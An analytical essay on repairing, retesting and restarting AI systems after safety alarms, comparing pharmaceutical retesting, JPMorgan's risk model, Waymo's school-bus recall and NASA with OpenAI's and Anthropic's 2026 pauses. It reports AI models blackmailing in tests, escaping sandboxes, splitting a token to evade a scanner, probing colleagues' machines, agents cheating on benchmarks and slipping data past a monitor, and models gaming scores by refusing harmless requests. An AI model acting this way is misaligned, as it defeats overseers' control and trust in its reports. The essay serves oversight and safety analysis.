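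They also investigated why the blackmail had happened. They considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded it, or whether it was a side effect of training for other skills. They came to favour a third explanation, that the safety training had a gap because nearly all of it consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that Claude, without relevant training, fell back on the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. To test this, they added tools and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises. The tools were of no use for the tasks, but Claude improved faster on the blackmail tests. The gain was small, but it is useful evidence because the repair addressed the suspected cause without copying the scenarios Claude had failed.

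Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the best version reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about aligned AIs affected behaviour in situations close to those documents, but on agentic tests the results were indistinguishable from those of a model without the extra training. The two companies used different models and methods, so the results don't contradict each other, but a project can't assume another developer's repair will work on its own model.

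### Ten failures and how the repairs generalised

The strongest evidence that repairs can generalise comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The researchers set AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents spent up to 48 hours proposing, testing and improving training methods, and found methods that reduced all ten failures.

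The agents were openly working to raise test scores, which would normally be a recipe for token fixes. The researchers took several precautions:

- Each method had to improve three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) at once. A method that made no progress on one of them got an overall score of zero.
- The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected any code that trained on benchmark data.
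- A held-out benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, checked each method on a new dataset, format or set of scenarios. The leading method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures.
- Petri, an auditing tool, invented fresh scenarios and questioned each model over several turns. The repaired models did better in almost every comparison.
- The researchers applied the methods to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains persisted.

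A further experiment shows how much the range of benchmarks mattered. One team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and lowered the score on the other, for a result of −11.9%. Teams that optimised a single benchmark for resisting harmful requests produced almost no average change on the tests they hadn't seen, and some of their methods scored very well by making the model refuse harmless requests too. These are the token fixes that the formula is meant to prevent. The same kind of agents found real improvements when they had to satisfy several tests.

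Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents reduced alignment failures, closing 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the 85% was measured on benchmarks that the agents were optimising for, and the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The held-out evidence also varies in strength. For power seeking, the held-out test used new games from a benchmark that the agents had already optimised for, which is a much easier test than a new kind of task.

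The models in the main experiments had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test whether the repairs would last through extensive further training. Repairs for five of the ten failures also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points, although the samples were too small to be sure these drops were real.

The same team also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired model scored 65% on Petri, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to choose its repairs, so this result is weaker evidence than a high score in the main experiments, where Petri was a held-out test.

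*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents under pressure to produce good results will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing failures that existing benchmarks can measure, but still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Repeated retesting creates the same problem for human engineers. In ten cases, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format and tried to get it past the monitor. The researchers did not report any method produced by cheating as a success, but these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

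### From suspected cause to repair

Kutasov and colleagues describe a process Anthropic now follows for this kind of failure. Staff propose a root cause and test it with experiments. They then develop a repair, check it on a test that differs from the training, and apply it to a large training run while watching for unexpected effects. The order matters because engineers who start by looking for a change that stops the alarm can always think up a cause to match it afterwards.

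Before starting the repair, the project should write down the suspected cause and what engineers would expect to see if it is the real one. If the cause is safety training that didn't include tools, adding tools to the training should help, and the fault should be worse in tasks that use tools. If neither prediction holds, the engineers have probably found the wrong cause, even if the system now passes the original test. OpenAI could have tested its July repair this way by checking whether agents still looked for a way out after it closed the hole in the package store.

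Before the repair begins, the project should also choose which tests to reserve, and someone outside the repair team should keep them. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block their agents from the held-out data, which is safer than telling them not to read it. The reserved tests should include a different kind of task as well as new questions, since a chat test can miss a fault that appears only when the model acts as an agent. If engineers use a reserved test to choose between repairs, they need another one for the final check. The restart authority should receive a list of which tests the project used for training, for selection and for neither, because a pass means something different in each case.

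Training directly on the failed test is sometimes the right repair. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense for a narrow problem, such as one specific trick that gets around a model's safeguards. The test covers most of what could go wrong there. Such training is a poor choice when the failure is a symptom of a broader problem, as blackmail was.

If the fault appeared partway through training, engineers should consider returning to a checkpoint from before it appeared, removing the cause and training again from there. Training the faulty model further may only hide the fault. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and others, who deliberately gave models hidden malicious behaviour and found that it could survive several kinds of safety training.

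Going back to an earlier checkpoint means repeating the training done since then, so managers will be tempted to patch the newer model instead. Engineers may also have to go back further than the last checkpoint that passed, because a fault can develop well before a test first detects it. If they don't change the tasks or rewards that taught the behaviour, the model will probably learn it again, and the repeated training will have been wasted.

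Restoring an earlier checkpoint can't fix some faults. If Anthropic is right that Claude's blackmail came from the text it was first trained on and a gap in later safety training, every previous version had the same gap. Engineers then have to add the missing training and rely on tests they kept out of that training to check whether it worked.

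## Retesting after the repair, and how a retest can mislead

A faulty system can still pass a retest even if the project keeps its tests out of training. Engineers can repeat the test until the system happens to pass, or managers can change what the test measures. A company can also announce that the repair is complete before anyone knows whether it works in ordinary use. None of this requires bad faith, and each has happened in an industry with far more testing experience than AI developers have.

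### Trying until it passes

AI models often behave differently from one run to the next, so a faulty one can pass by luck. If it passes each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

P(at least one pass in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A faulty system that passes 20% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one pass in five tries (1 − 0.8^5) and an 89% chance in ten.

Rerunning an identical deterministic test gives the same result every time, but small changes between runs give a faulty system another chance to pass by luck. Engineers might reword an instruction, train the model a little longer or change the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They may sincerely regard the tenth attempt as the first test of an improved version, but if none of their changes affected the fault, the same faulty system has had ten chances to pass.

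A pass is much weaker evidence when the project can repeat the test. In the earlier example, where half of all repairs worked and a faulty system passed 20% of the time, one pass meant an 83% chance that the system was sound. If the project allows itself five tries and reports only the pass, that chance falls to 60%. With ten tries it falls to 53%, barely above the 50% chance before any retest.

The failures would have revealed the fault. If a sound system passes 95% of runs and occasionally fails by chance, four failures followed by a pass are about 14,000 times as likely to come from the faulty system as from the sound one. A restart authority would refuse the restart if it saw all five results, but might well approve it after seeing only the last.

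### Barr Laboratories and the failed drug tests

Drug manufacturers have faced this temptation for decades. Tablets might have to contain between 90% and 110% of the stated amount of the active ingredient. When a sample from a batch tests at 89%, either the batch is bad and the manufacturer loses it, or somebody in the laboratory made a mistake.

In 1992, the US government asked a federal court to make Barr Laboratories suspend, recall or change many of its products. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* (Wolin, 1993), the government argued that a single failing result means the batch fails unless the firm can invalidate that result. Barr said that a batch had failed only if further testing confirmed the first result. Judge Wolin found the government's view extreme, since it would condemn a batch for one bad tablet in a million, but he didn't accept Barr's procedure either.

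When Barr's laboratory found no explanation for a failed chemical test, two more analysts retested the same sample. If both of their results passed, and the average of all three results passed too, Barr released the batch. With a minimum of 90, for example, results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass because they average 90.3. But chemical tests are imprecise, and with results this close together, the true value could easily be below 90. Wolin rejected the two-out-of-three rule, even though other firms used it.

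He required firms to investigate before retesting and to decide in advance when the testing would end. If the results were still unsatisfactory then, the firm had to reject the batch. He held that a laboratory error justifies a new test to replace the spoiled one. But if the fault arose in manufacturing, the first result was genuine, and "additional testing alone cannot infuse the product with quality".

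The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar line in its guidance to manufacturers. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) isn't legally binding, but it describes what the agency considers good practice. The FDA had found firms repeating tests until one passed and then disregarding the failures, which it calls "testing into compliance". Its answer has several parts:

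- The firm sets the maximum number of retests in a written procedure beforehand and doesn't adjust it to the results.
- A passing retest replaces a failure only if investigators have found and documented an error in the laboratory that caused the failure. Otherwise, every result counts towards the decision.
- Reviewers look at individual results, because averages can mislead. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, and so do 80, 85 and 105. The first set tends to confirm that the batch is weak, and the second suggests that the results may be unreliable.
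- The investigation goes ahead even if the firm throws the batch away, since the same cause may have affected other batches.

These rules leave some room for judgement. The FDA gives the example of a product with a lower limit of 90.0% that first tests at 89.5%. Seven retests then give results between 98.8% and 99.1%. Investigators find no laboratory error and nothing unusual in the production records, and the batch's other tests agree with the retests. The firm might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong and release the batch. Barr would have needed only two passing retests and an acceptable average to release it.

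An AI developer could object that a model's behaviour varies far more than a chemical test does. The closer comparison may be with microbiological tests, which depend on living organisms. Wolin was more willing to accept averaging and repeated testing for those, as long as Barr did not go back to throwing away its first results. The objection is fair for faults whose frequency matters, such as flattering users. A single flattering answer after a repair is weak evidence, so the project should compare rates over many runs.

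Calling a result an outlier is a poor reason to dismiss it when the danger lies in the rare exception. The FDA does not let firms dismiss an odd result from a test of whether tablets differ from one another, because the result may accurately reflect an uneven product. A model that breaks out of its sandbox in 1 run out of 200 is also uneven, and reporting that it behaved well in 99.5% of runs would hide the result the test was meant to find.

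### JPMorgan's new risk model

A project can also keep the number of runs fixed and change what it measures. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, did this in January 2012. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

The office had built up a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The bank limited such positions partly through value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on 1 trading day in 20. In January, the office's VaR went over its $95 million limit, and the growing position also pushed the whole bank over its own VaR limit for four days.

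The bank temporarily raised the limits. At the end of January, the office adopted a new VaR model, which cut its reported VaR by about half. That ended the breach without making the portfolio any safer, and the traders then enlarged it. Between 1 January and 30 April, the office breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times, across five measures. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

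The new model also contained mistakes. According to the bank's own investigation, a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved one of the model's volatility estimates. In May, the bank went back to the old model, and the office's average VaR for the first quarter rose from the reported $67 million to $129 million. The change of model alone moved the same portfolio from well under its $95 million limit to well over it.

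Staff had started work on the new model before the breach and believed the old one overstated the risk, so they may have had a reasonable case for replacing it. But once the limit was breached, the office had much to gain from a lower reading. That called for an especially careful review, but it also gave the reviewers a reason to hurry. Enforcing the old limit would have forced the office to shrink its position in January, before most of the losses.

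### When a project may change its threshold

Thresholds are sometimes wrong, and a project that can never correct one will keep getting false alarms. But changing a threshold requires evidence of an error in the tripwire itself. The hospital staff had such evidence when they repaired an alert that appeared for the wrong patients, which was an error whether or not anyone found the alert annoying. A bank also has it if it shows that its VaR model double-counts a loss. Repeatedly exceeding the limit is not sufficient evidence, because a dangerous system would also repeatedly exceed a well-chosen limit.

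The record of a justified change should contain at least:

- the date when someone first proposed the change, and whether a trip was open at the time
- the error in the old measure, with evidence that doesn't depend on the latest trip
- readings from both measures on the same system over the same period
- the new measure's performance on past cases where people know what happened
- the name of the approver, who should not be waiting for the system to restart

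Past cases can quickly expose a bad measure. If losses should exceed value at risk (VaR) on 1 day in 20, there should be about three such days in 60. Ten such days would suggest the model understates the risk. An AI developer can run a revised monitor on old incidents and on faults that engineers have planted, then count how many the old version caught but the new one misses.

The project should also resolve an open trip under the measure in force when it happened, and can then adopt the better one. If the old reading was plainly a mistake, the restart authority can say so in a waiver, so that others can examine the decision. Replacing the measure instead removes the breach from later reports without anyone having to sign a statement that the limit was exceeded. Developers raise the same problem on a larger scale when they revise their own frontier safety frameworks.

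### Waymo's repairs for school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo found a software fault that contributed to the problem. A car might slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on.

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The district had documented 19 violations, five of them after 5 November, when Waymo had written to reassure it about software updates.

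Waymo updated the software on 17 November and told the district that it had fixed the issue. It believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. On 1 December, it received its 20th citation of the school year, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Three days later, the district showed Waymo the new violation and again asked it to stay off the roads while students were travelling to and from school. The district says Waymo disagreed with its risk assessment and refused.

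On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which stayed in service. The company also tested its software with the district's own buses that month. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. At least ten of these came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, and at least five came after the update meant to fix the problem.

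One of the January violations shows how a system can fail after its software has done part of the job. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped on 12 January for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

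The investigation was still open, so the agent's mistake may not be the whole explanation. But a retest of the driving software alone could not have caught that mistake. Passengers and schoolchildren depend on the software, the remote agents and the way the two communicate, so a retest has to cover all three. Likewise, if an AI system's monitor passes difficult cases to a person, a retest has to cover the monitor, the person and the communication between them.

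Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning, so "better than human drivers" looks like a weak standard for a repair, at least on that street. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped, however badly other people drive. Comparing a company's cars with human drivers may give useful information about overall safety, but it can't show that the cars now stop as the law requires.

### What the later counts show

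NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair in November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true. Austin's count is weak evidence of whether the November update helped. The district documented 19 violations in roughly the first three and a half months of the school year and five in the next six weeks, which included the winter holiday. That is about one per week of school in both periods.

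The lack of citations since March is better evidence of improvement. If violations had continued independently at about one a week, the chance of none in even ten school weeks would be about 1 in 22,000. This estimate assumes that people were still looking for violations and Waymo was still driving near school buses. A citation also requires someone to record the violation and act on it, so citation counts may miss some incidents.

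NHTSA's figure has weaknesses too. A blog post, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), notes that the total number of incidents is hidden. Most of the incidents could have come after the repair simply because that period was longer, Waymo's cars drove more, or people had started watching for incidents. Bot Mutiny also points out that opening an inquiry is not a finding. In mid-November 2026, NHTSA had not yet decided whether the repair was adequate or what had caused the later incidents.

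Waymo's announcement in November 2025 that the repair was "complete" was premature, though its later changes may well have solved the problem. "Complete" meant that every affected vehicle had the new software, which Waymo could check from its own records. That did not show whether the cars now stopped for school buses, and the district found out before Waymo did, through its cameras and staff.

### A retest protocol

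Someone who has to judge a retest should look for five things:

1. The project fixed the number of runs, and the result that would count as a pass, before the first run.
2. It used held-out tests as well as the test that tripped, and ran them on the whole system, including any people who take part in its decisions.
3. It kept every failure on record, with the number of earlier repairs that had failed. It set a failure aside only after finding an error in the test itself.
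4. If it changed the measure, it reported the old one beside the new one.
5. Someone outside the project counts recurrences after the restart.

The number of runs a retest needs depends on how rare the fault is. If the fault originally appeared in 1% of runs, a system that still has it would have a 74% chance of getting through 30 runs without showing it (0.99^30), and a 5% chance of getting through 300. As a rule of thumb, reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/r clean runs, where r is the rate at which the fault appeared before the repair.

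For a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs, this means 30,000 clean runs, which may be impossible if each run takes an AI agent several days. Engineers can instead recreate the conditions in which the tripwire triggered, where the fault should show up more often. OpenAI ran this kind of test when it replayed its long-running model's sessions. If the project can't run enough tests either way, it should say so and add a safeguard to contain the fault if it is still there.

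A system that fails its retest goes back to the investigators. The next version gets a new set of runs, but its record should include the number of the attempt. Otherwise, a project could follow the rule on every retest and still keep retesting new versions until one passes. By the fourth attempt, the most likely problem is that the investigators have the wrong cause.

Whoever counts recurrences needs access to the evidence and no stake in the result. A later court order gave the FDA this role at Barr. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reports that for two years after the FDA approved each reintroduced product's validation, Barr had to tell the agency about failed tests on that product. Barr could leave out a failure only if it had clearly documented it as a laboratory error, so it still had to report failures when its investigation was inconclusive.

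Austin's school district had no such arrangement with Waymo, but it could count violations because they happened on public roads in front of its buses. Most failures of an AI system inside a company leave no trace outsiders can see. The developer therefore has to agree before the restart what counts as a recurrence, who will receive the logs, how long the counting will last and how many recurrences will stop the system again. If the fault could do serious harm, one recurrence should be enough to stop it.

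## Deciding on restart inside the company

After a repaired system passes its retest, someone still has to decide whether it may run. Projects can skip this decision without noticing, because running the system again feels natural once staff have cleared the alarm. Older industries treat clearing the alarm (a reset) and letting the system run (a restart) as separate steps.

### Clearing an alarm is not permission to run

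ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that releasing the stop button not restart the machine. Once pressed, the button stays locked until someone releases it by hand at the same spot. Releasing it only makes a restart possible, and an operator must then give a separate command to start the machine. The person at the button may not know that a colleague still has an arm inside the machine, so the delay between the two steps gives somebody a chance to look.

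On British railways, the Train Protection and Warning System automatically applies the brakes when a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The driver can reset the equipment in the cab but must speak to the signaller before moving, because there may be another train ahead. Drivers have sometimes reset the equipment and driven on without making the call, which the industry calls a "reset and continue" incident.

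Besides being impatient, a driver could sincerely believe that the stop was minor. An older warning system also stopped the train if the driver was slow to acknowledge its horn, and early cab displays did not clearly show which system had applied the brakes. Later displays show the cause, which helps, but once the driver has reset the equipment, only a rule prevents him or her from moving the train.

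OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two responses when a monitor pauses a task run by the company's model Astra. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before continuing, so one person can clear the alarm and resume the work almost in one step. In software that uses the model directly, the task stops and somebody has to restart it. Letting one person do both at once is reasonable for a small task, since most alarms are false and the user can see what the model was doing. In a training run with hundreds of agents, clearing an alarm should never automatically resume the work.

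### Who may grant a waiver

Separating the two acts achieves little if the same impatient person performs both. Let p be the chance that a restarted system causes serious harm, H the size of that harm, D the cost of waiting until the danger is gone, and s the share of the harm that would fall on the person deciding. Somebody who weighs only personal losses will restart whenever

p × s × H < D

Suppose that p is 1%, H is 1,000 units and D is 5. The total expected harm from restarting is 10 units, which is more than D, so the project should wait. If only a fifth of the harm would fall on the manager, the manager's expected loss is 2 units, which is less than D, so restarting looks better to the manager. A manager who reads the evidence correctly and reports it honestly can therefore still make the wrong decision for everyone else.

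After NASA lost a second space shuttle, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report recommended creating an independent technical authority that alone could waive technical requirements. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

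NASA first set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer. By 2006, it was exercising that authority through engineers and directors at its field centres, with funding separate from the programmes they checked. If these engineers and a programme manager disagree, they take the dispute to more senior managers. NASA prefers to settle it before anyone acts, but its rules let the manager proceed at risk in the meantime, as long as the next level up knows. This is weaker than the board's proposal, because the engineers can't always stop work until someone resolves their objection.

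In June 2006, at the readiness review for the shuttle Discovery, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded that they opposed launching, because foam could still come loose from part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Both accepted his decision, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

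One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right. But the process was better than the one before Challenger, when managers above the booster project apparently did not know that a launch constraint existed. In 2006, Griffin, the head of the agency, overruled written objections himself, so he could not later claim he hadn't known about them.

An independent authority can also be too cautious. If it loses nothing from a delay, it has little reason ever to approve a restart. Written restart criteria limit both excessive caution and premature approval, because the authority has to approve a system that meets them and has to sign a waiver for one that does not.

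OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), divides the work much as NASA did in 2006. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the advisers can't withhold a waiver. A board committee oversees these decisions. In its accounts of this year's earlier restarts, OpenAI doesn't say what the group recommended or who gave approval.

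### OpenAI's restarts in 2026

OpenAI restarted stopped work several times in 2026. The table compares four of these restarts and leaves out the resumption of cyber evaluations on 7 July.

| | Long-running model | Training for release | Largest RL run | September pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unwanted actions in internal use, including a sandbox escape | The Hugging Face break-in, with concern about Astra's cyber ability | The same | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error |
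| What stopped | Internal access to the model | RL on the latest models meant for release | A large run for future versions of Astra | RL training and internal use of the most capable models |
| How long | Unpublished; access returned several weeks before 20 July | Two weeks | Until 28 August | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Published restart criteria | None before the restart | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Repairs after attempted break-outs; no internet access |
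| Who decided | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named in press reports |
| Outside check of the restart | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Later incidents | Nothing serious, according to OpenAI | The September escape | The September escape, 23 days later | None in press reports of the restart |

### The long-running model

OpenAI had good reason to stop the long-running model. In one test, the model had to find a faster way of training a small language model and post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It instead followed the public benchmark's instructions, which called for a submission to the code-sharing site GitHub, and spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox to make one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

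In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them as its program ran, so the full token never reached the scanner. It told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

When OpenAI replayed the model's earlier sessions, it judged every action that the safeguards missed to be low severity. In one case, the model tried without good reason to log into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

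These ratings depend partly on luck, because the login attempts failed and the command never ran. A reviewer who considers what nearly happened might rate both as more serious. Whoever decides on the restart should know who assigned the ratings and whether that person was waiting to use the model again. OpenAI's account covers neither point. The company published it on 20 July, weeks after access had returned, so outsiders couldn't question the ratings before the restart.

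### The August restarts

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon opened a more limited and secure way to execute code. It then reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could resume, moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads had still not resumed.

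Restarting in parts is good practice because each workload gets its own decision, a mistake affects less of the company's research, and staff can learn from the first restarts before approving the riskier ones. It was also expensive for OpenAI, which reports "great cost and delays". Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

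OpenAI treated its largest planned RL run more cautiously. On 18 August, it said it would hold the run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Those are useful restart criteria, though OpenAI did not publish how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run ten days later, saying it had put new safety and security requirements in place and describing higher standards for the training environment.

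OpenAI's reasons for the hold were partly about the model, but it restarted mostly because of changes to the model's surroundings. A secure sandbox is not evidence that a model has stopped trying to get out. OpenAI may well have gathered the evidence it wanted without publishing it, but a published restart record would let readers match each condition to the result that satisfied it.

The same announcement does include test results for Astra. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets around them to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests with the production safeguards off, while Astra never did. These results are much better evidence than a patched server, because they measure the behaviour behind the break-in.

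This evidence is limited in three ways. OpenAI does not give the number of tests, and even zero attempts in 50 tests would be compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Astra may have recognised the planted targets as a test. The results are also for the version of Astra that OpenAI was preparing to release, but the restarted run was for a future version, and further RL could change how that version behaves.

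According to Fortune, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development when a model reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework just as its models approached or reached such thresholds. Unlike JPMorgan's convenient new risk model, the announced changes make the safeguards stricter. But while a standard is being rewritten, outsiders can't easily tell which version a restart has to meet.

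### The September escape and the restart on 1 October

The research model escaped through a configuration error on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. NDTV gives the date as 2 September, which must be a misprint. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and said the pause had lasted 11 days, which fits 20 September.

During the pause, OpenAI used AI agents to test its new research environment, and they broke out. According to the company's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers meant to separate them. They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown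 systems.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The Straits Times reports that they have since done so and published a record of the flaw, which gives outsiders independent confirmation of at least one of OpenAI's findings. The case also shows why a restart authority should check which version of a program is running, because a fix can be in the source code for months before it reaches users.

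Before a restart, a project can estimate how many flaws it has yet to find by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%, so its 8 flaws are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. The teams found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which makes their lists overlap more. OpenAI used several teams of agents, so it could have made such an estimate, which would have been more informative to the restart authority than a list of patches.

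According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. That still leaves routes that are hard to use and routes that the monitors can see. A hard route might take hours to exploit, and the long-running model spent an hour on one in the spring or early summer. If agents use a visible route, safety depends on how fast somebody responds. The 30-minute rule helps, but an agent can do a good deal of damage in half an hour.

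### What METR and Redwood had not verified

On 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research published a summary of their review of OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the review ran from 21 July to 11 August and assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so the summary is not a comment on the October restart. METR and Redwood noted that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they found, and their review did not cover the repairs that OpenAI made in September.

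The October restart had less outside scrutiny than the headlines suggest. METR and Redwood had each sent one researcher, and the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. In three weeks, they found the exploit that could hide hundreds of actions, and also found that Codex agents might be able to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. OpenAI's own staff knew the system far better than they did. As far as press reports show, no similar outside review of the new environment had appeared before training resumed.

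OpenAI received a 61-page report from the review, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. A company has good reason to keep details of a security flaw private, at least until it has fixed the flaw, but readers can't tell whether a summary also omits an unfavourable judgement. METR and Redwood expect future reviews to be more open.

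### A shelved model and Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI also decided against going ahead at least once. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better at staying within scope, but the good results for one version had not carried over reliably to the next.

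OpenAI reportedly planned to reuse GPT-6.1's base model, which is the model after its initial training on large amounts of text and before RL. Returning to the base is a sound repair if later training caused the fault, but if the fault began in the base, the next model will inherit it. Whether to reuse the base should therefore depend on what investigators found about the cause, and OpenAI has not made those findings public.

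Anthropic also paused some work over the summer, halting cyber evaluations from 23 July and suspending its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Axios reports that the company had found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

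Anthropic's pauses were voluntary. It had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced another delay, this time before a model existed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage from Dario Amodei's essay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had, so it postponed pretraining, the initial training stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

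Stopping before training is cheaper than stopping partway through, and it avoids having to work out what a half-trained model has already learned. The announcement sets a standard as well as an earliest date, which is better than a date alone, but Anthropic has described the standard publicly only in general terms. In January, outsiders will be able to see whether training has started, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the security and alignment work is finished.

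As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. The wait gives staff time to find problems in the model before using it to build the next one. It will be more useful if Anthropic also decides in advance which tests to run in that time and which results would extend it.

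On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models, along with limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Shared standards would make companies' restart decisions easier to compare, and a company that delayed a restart to meet them would have less reason to fear that its rivals had restarted without doing so.

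### Real repairs or convenient restarts

There are two plausible ways to read OpenAI's record. On the generous reading, the company gave up weeks of training in a close race, rebuilt its research environment and examined each workload before letting it resume. It looked for flaws in its repairs and found serious ones. It withheld GPT-6.1 after the model did badly in tests. It also reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, which a company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to do.

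On the harsher reading, OpenAI judged its own repairs every time and wanted them to pass. It published no measurable criteria beforehand and did not name the people who decided. Outsiders usually learned about a restart after it had happened. An agent escaped again within a month of the August restart. The order in which work resumed can also support this reading, since OpenAI restarted the large frontier run while still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

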